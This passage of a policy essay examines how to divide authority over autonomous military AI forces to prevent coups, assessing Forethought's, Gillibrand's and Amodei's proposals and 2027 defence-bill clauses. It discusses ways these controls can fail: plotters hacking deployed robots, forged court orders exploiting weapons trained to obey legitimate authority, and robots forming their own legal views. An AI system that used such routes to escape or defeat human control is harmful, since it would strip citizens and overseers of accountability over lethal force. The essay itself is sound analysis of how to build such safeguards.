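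Judges may also be too deferential. When the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it was reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. A judge with that attitude might sign whatever the defense secretary sent. But Congress had given Hegseth the decision about suppliers, and the judges were only reviewing it. A statute that required a judge's own finding before the force could be activated would leave less room for deference.

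A judge on call who had to answer one narrow question could do so the same night. The Anthropic cases took about six months to produce their main rulings, which would be too slow during an invasion, but that is how long ordinary litigation takes.

Senior officers would be the fastest and best-informed approvers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is an obvious candidate in the United States, because the law makes the chairman the president's chief military adviser and gives him no command over forces. But the president can dismiss the chairman at any time, as Trump did with General Charles Brown in February 2025. Protecting the chairman from dismissal would solve that problem, but it would also let a general whom nobody could remove overrule an elected president. Turkey's generals saw themselves as guardians of the constitution, and they overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980.

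A panel that mixes all three can approve more illegal orders than a judge alone if the leader controls one member. Suppose a judge, an opposition legislator and a general sit on a panel, and any two can release the robots. With the same independent 10 percent error rates as before, an illegal order goes through 2.8 percent of the time. But if the head of government can dismiss the general and the general always agrees, the leader needs only one of the other two. The order then goes through 19 percent of the time, almost twice as often as if the judge decided alone. Removing the general and requiring both of the others to consent would cut the figure to 1 percent, but if each can be reached in time on 95 percent of occasions, both would be available on only about 90 percent.

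## Applying the tests to the proposals made for AI forces

Published proposals for AI forces give little detail about who would sit on an approving panel or when it would vote. The closest to shared authorization come from Forethought's researchers, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Judging them requires knowing which authority each one divides, how often it requires consent, what happens if nobody responds, who is accountable for the result, and whether the second approver is independent of the leader. Gillibrand's bill is 33 pages long and Amodei's proposal is one paragraph of an essay, so a gap in the bill is more serious than one in the essay.

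### Forethought's rule against control by one person

Forethought recommends that "no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest two ways to do this. An order to a large AI force could pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, any of whom could refuse to pass it on. Alternatively, the order could require approval from several high-ranking officials, and judges might have the power to veto it.

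Whether a government limits command or activation, it has to decide how many robots are "enough". Suppose it chooses 1,500, roughly the strength of a few small battalions. If no general may command more than 1,500, the thirty thousand robots in the depot example need twenty separate commanders, and nobody below the head of government could direct them all against an invader. If instead no general may *activate* more than 1,500 without approval, one general can still command the whole force once it is approved. The limit on command would repeat the divided command of Leyte Gulf on a larger scale. It would also forbid an Autonomous Warfare Command that directed its own drones in battle, while the limit on activation would not.

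Sending orders through the hierarchy preserves unity of command, because each robot still has one commander, who has one superior. A head of government could no longer send orders straight to the robots, as Diem's palace did to South Vietnamese divisions. Generals have good reason to support this, since they lose control of their forces when a leader bypasses them. Responsibility is no harder to trace than in any other military operation. The rule should apply only to activating the robots and changing where they may operate, so that it doesn't delay every strike.

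The weakness is that the leader can usually dismiss anyone in the hierarchy. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through four officers, each with an even chance of refusing. It would get through on the first attempt only about 6 percent of the time. But if the leader can replace anyone who refuses and try again, the order will eventually get through, after four dismissals on average. That might take an hour if replacements are close by.

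The law could provide that when a leader removes an officer during an activation, the officer's existing deputy takes over and the legislature learns of the removal at once. This would prevent the leader from bringing in a loyalist from outside. It would not delay lawful orders, because the deputy is already at headquarters, and the same rule would cover an officer killed by the enemy. It would not stop a leader who had spent years appointing loyalists as both officers and deputies.

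Approval by high-ranking officials is harder to assess, because the result depends on whether they consent once to a campaign or separately to each mission. The leader could also dismiss officials in the executive branch, so most of the independence would have to come from the judge.

The strongest remaining objection to this version is that if every official and a judge hold a veto, an invader could block the use of the force by killing or cutting off any one of them. A threshold rule with named alternates would mostly solve this problem. The law could require approval from any two of three officials and give a judge on call two hours to object. The judge's silence would count as consent for an operation at the border, but not for one near the capital. The officials would be accountable for the decision to use the force, and the judge only for finding that the legal conditions for using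 it were met.

Forethought also advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that secret tampering by one company could not subvert the whole force. Commanders could reasonably worry that robots from different companies may share data badly, since poor coordination is one way coup-proofing weakens armies. A common communications standard, tested in joint exercises, would reduce the problem. According to Liang, the robotics command in the Senate's draft defence bill would be responsible for interoperability, among other duties.

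An approval rule does nothing against a plotter who doesn't need to give orders. The Forethought researchers warn that someone with exclusive access to very capable AI might hack into robots the military has already deployed. Protecting against that is a matter of computer security, which a second signature could even weaken if it depends on a network the plotter can enter.

### Gillibrand's vote in Congress

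Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. It would forbid the Pentagon to "develop, procure, field, or employ an autonomous weapon system", with four exceptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects;
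- the interception of surface-to-air missiles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

Before fielding an excepted weapon, the defense secretary would have to certify that it had passed legal review and realistic testing, and that it would operate only within set limits of time and place. For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary would have to ask Congress, and the weapon "may only be fielded if Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval". The approval would expire after three years. The bill would therefore allow even fully autonomous weapons with consent. One outside expert, González, told Responsible Statecraft that it would be misleading to say the bill prohibits the military's use of AI.

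Gillibrand's bill would give Congress a share in authorization at a very early stage. In the depot example, the legislators vote when the head of government wants to release the robots. Under the bill, Congress would vote years earlier, when the Pentagon first wanted to put robots in the depots. Once Congress agreed, the president and the commanders would decide when to use them within the approved limits, and no legislator could stop a strike or choose a target.

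The procedure keeps Congress out of the details because legislators could not amend the resolution. They could only accept or reject the secretary's request, much as the Bundestag does with a deployment. Because a joint resolution goes to the president like a bill, the requirement should also avoid the constitutional problem for which the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *Chadha*.

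But Congress would find it hard to withdraw its approval before the three years ran out, because that would take another law, which the president could veto. After three years, the permission would end unless Congress renewed it, and the secretary could ask for renewal by certifying that the weapon had stayed within its limits.

The timetable is reasonable in peacetime. A member has up to 30 days after the request to introduce the resolution, and a committee that has not acted within 20 days loses control of it. If everyone used all the time allowed, the resolution would reach the floor 50 days after the request. Opponents could not filibuster it in the Senate, because the bill limits debate there to ten hours. But the bill has no matching procedure for the House floor, so House leaders could leave the resolution on the calendar and never hold a vote. The Pentagon would then go without the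 weapon even though there was no recorded refusal for it to contest.

The bill's most serious fault is that its requirement for a joint resolution makes no allowance for emergencies in wartime. Suppose that in the first week of a conflict an enemy jams the links between American drones and their operators. The Pentagon has a tested version that can choose its own targets, but may not field it until both chambers vote. Even an excepted weapon has to wait 30 days after the secretary's certification. The bill does allow for emergencies in its rule on notice. The secretary must normally notify Congress 15 days before deploying high-risk AI, but in "extraordinary circumstances" may do so up to 48 hours afterwards.

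A narrow defensive exception would answer this. To repel an attack on the country, its forces or an ally, the secretary could field a weapon that had already passed its tests, but only outside the United States and for 30 days. Both chambers of Congress would have to vote before the thirtieth day, when the weapon would have to come out of service unless they had approved it. A president might still provoke an incident abroad to gain the 30 days, but could not lawfully use the exception to send the weapons into an American city.

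The exception would be useless if the Pentagon had nothing ready to field, and the bill does not make clear whether development can begin before Congress votes. It bans development as well as fielding, and lets the secretary ask for permission to develop a weapon, but requires the joint resolution only for fielding. A cautious Pentagon lawyer might conclude that nobody may build a prototype before the vote, which would leave Congress to judge a weapon that did not exist. Adding a sentence that allows development and testing on military ranges would remove the doubt without putting any weapon into service.

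The exceptions also need clearer wording. Read literally, the exception for surface-to-air missiles, which ground forces fire at aircraft, would not cover intercepting a ballistic missile aimed at Chicago, and a city is not obviously an "installation" under the exception for local defence. The section-by-section analysis from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026) gives missile interception as an example of local defence, so she probably did not intend this gap. Drafters could close it by allowing supervised defences to shoot down any incoming missile, shell or unmanned aircraft.

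The bill provides too little protection against a coup. The secretary's request must state where, when and against what a weapon may operate, but those limits would be in a classified annex. The resolution would identify the weapon only by the date of the request, even though the bill elsewhere requires the resolution to name the weapon and its mission. Voters could not tell from the resolution whether Congress had allowed the weapon to operate inside the United States. A president whose party controlled both chambers could also win approval on a party-line vote, then keep the weapons for three years without asking again. The smallest remedy is to include in every approval a published sentence that bars using the weapon inside the United States unless Congress votes separately to allow it.

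Another complaint about the bill concerns the pace of targeting. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) calls the bill laudable but cites a report in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a rate "beyond human scope". A vote in Congress would not slow that rate, because the vote would take place before the weapon entered service. The complaint applies instead to another part of the bill, under which AI may not replace "accountable human judgment" in decisions to use force. One person judging 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each.

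That part of the bill also requires the Pentagon to identify "an accountable human decision-maker or accountable chain of decision-makers" for each high-risk use of AI. The second half would let the Pentagon list everyone from the operator to the secretary, which wouldn't help an investigator. Without it, the Pentagon would have to name one person, who could approve classes of targets in advance instead of looking at each one.

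No other senator had co-sponsored the bill when Gillibrand announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

### Amodei's court orders and off switch

Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons be required to respond to "mechanisms of constitutional and command accountability" instead of blindly following orders. His examples are court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He offers two methods, which a government could combine: judges or a legal review panel could hold an off switch, and developers could train the weapons "to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight authority".

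He would apply the rule especially to systems that coordinate or direct other weapons. This is sensible because one coordinating system is far easier to inspect than thirty thousand robots. The rule would be harder to apply to drones that coordinate among themselves without a central system.

Unlike the other proposals, an off switch lets the force act without asking anyone unless the judges stop it. The commander therefore loses no time at the start of a war. But the judges would have to notice an unlawful operation, understand it and agree to stop it while it was under way. Congress has the same difficulty under the War Powers Resolution. During a coup, the judges may have only an hour or two to act.

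The off switch has the opposite problem abroad, because judges share operational command if they can stop some robots while others go on fighting, as the parliamentary commissioner did. The unity of command objection is stronger here than anywhere else in the three proposals.

However, the result depends on how the switch works. A law could let the judges end only the whole operation, and only on a stated legal ground, such as a finding that Congress never authorized the war. The commander would then have a fixed time to bring the robots home, and they could defend themselves on the way, like the patrol boats. The judges would be responsible for their finding, which they would have to put in writing, and the commander would be responsible for the withdrawal.

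At home, the switch should work immediately. Amodei's separate proposal to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons would make this easier. He sees no justification for using them against Americans, and ideally the ban would cover the police too. Under such a ban, a judge would only have to establish that the robots were active in the capital, which would be easy to observe, rather than weigh evidence about a distant war.

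A complete domestic ban would suit the United States better than most countries. Amodei accepts that a country may need autonomous weapons against an invader, and gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. But Ukraine has done most of its fighting on its own territory, as the general in the depot example would have to do. A country in that position needs an exception for areas that a foreign army is attacking. A judge could certify the attack and mark the boundary of the exempt area, as the panel does for the patrol boats.

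Training the weapons to recognise legitimate authority raises a different objection, because a commander has to know in advance whether the force will obey and can't be sure of that if a robot forms its own view of the law. Even the courts took months to rule on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, and a robot that received a president's order and a judge's injunction in the same minute would have to settle a harder question in seconds. An enemy might also exploit the training by sending forged court orders.

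The smallest change that would help is to stop relying on the weapons for legal interpretation. A statute could name one court and require the weapons to accept its orders only with a digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without the court's secret key. The weapons would check the signature and would not have to decide whether the judge was right. Commanders would know whose order could stop the force, and lawyers could argue about that order in front of people.

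Training still has one advantage, because a leader who arrests the judges also takes control of the switch, while robots trained to refuse to fire on a parliament would keep refusing. A reasonable compromise would limit such training to plainly unlawful orders, which American soldiers must already refuse, and leave every doubtful case to the named court. The legislature should write and publish the list of plainly unlawful orders. If the developer wrote it, a company would be deciding when an army may disobey, which was Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic.

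### The Senate's defence bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require weapons to let "commanders and operators" exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", Liang reported. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind each target. The bill would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

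The clauses regulate how people in the existing chain of command design, test and use the weapons. They don't divide authority, because nobody outside the Pentagon has to consent. An officer who opposes Gillibrand's vote in Congress could support them without contradiction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, similarly asked the armed services committees to ensure that members of the armed forces hold "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons.

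Human control within the chain of command has also attracted more political support than a second consent. The committee's text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and includes substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The Republican majority accepted the text into the draft.

These clauses offer only limited protection against a coup. If a president orders the robots into the capital and a general considers the order and obeys, humans have exercised judgment and taken responsibility. One clause would make such an operation harder to justify. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Officers could cite that ban when they refused,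 but nothing would keep the robots locked if the officers obeyed.

Congress could strengthen the clauses by barring anyone from activating more than a set number of autonomous weapons inside the country until a judge certifies that a foreign force is attacking there. The general would still command the force alone, and the requirement would not affect campaigns abroad.

The clauses also leave responsibility unclear, which defenders of unity of command should recognise as a weakness. "Commanders and operators" share what the bill calls "ultimate" responsibility, and the required "appropriate levels of human judgment" have no clear definition. After a bad strike, the operator could blame the commander for choosing the area, and the commander could blame the operator for not stopping the weapon. Naming one commander for each operation would settle this, and Senator Schiff's HALO Act would do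 something similar. The named officer should be whoever set the weapon's area, time limit and targets, because those decisions matter most.

The House has taken less interest in human control. Its bill would have the Pentagon set or revise guidelines for AI that influences targeting and planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the House draft did not strengthen requirements for human oversight of autonomous weapons. Even if both chambers passed their bills, negotiators could drop the Senate's clauses.

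The bill has made little progress since the summer. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Democrats blocked it because of the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported, not because of its AI rules. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July and attached a disputed measure on voter eligibility. By early December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no compromise text, and the bill had apparently not become law. That is late but not unusual, as Congress has on average finished the defence bill in mid-November since the 1977 fiscal year.

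### Signs that a scheme is going wrong

A law that shares only authorization when it passes can later come to divide command. The clearest sign is that the conditions become more detailed. A committee that once released robots for a border region starts to specify roads, units and hours. Permissions get shorter, perhaps from fourteen days to one, so the general has to ask again in the middle of the fighting. The committee members want live video, then a liaison officer at headquarters, then a telephone line for exceptions. When the general begins to send them several versions of a plan to find out which one they will accept, they are helping to write it, even though none of them has ever given an order to a robot.

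When shared authorization is an empty formality, the signs are different. Approvals arrive faster than anyone could have read the requests, or are timestamped after the robots began moving. Most activations rely on an exception, and the exception for exercises grows fastest. The approvers see only a summary written by the commander's staff. Nobody outside the force has tried to open the lock without the code, as somebody should have done with the Minuteman. If a leader can dismiss every approver, they may all comply without anyone being dismissed.

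The same scheme can have both faults. A committee of the leader's allies might argue with the general about every bridge in a foreign war and then approve an operation in the capital without asking any questions.

The number of refusals is a poor measure by itself, because a government may ask only when it expects approval. An outside inspector could test the panel by slipping unlawful requests into its drills without telling the members which ones they are. A panel that catches nine out of ten such requests would let four or more through in a set of ten only about 1 percent of the time. If the panel lets that many through, the country should change its members or what they see before they vote.
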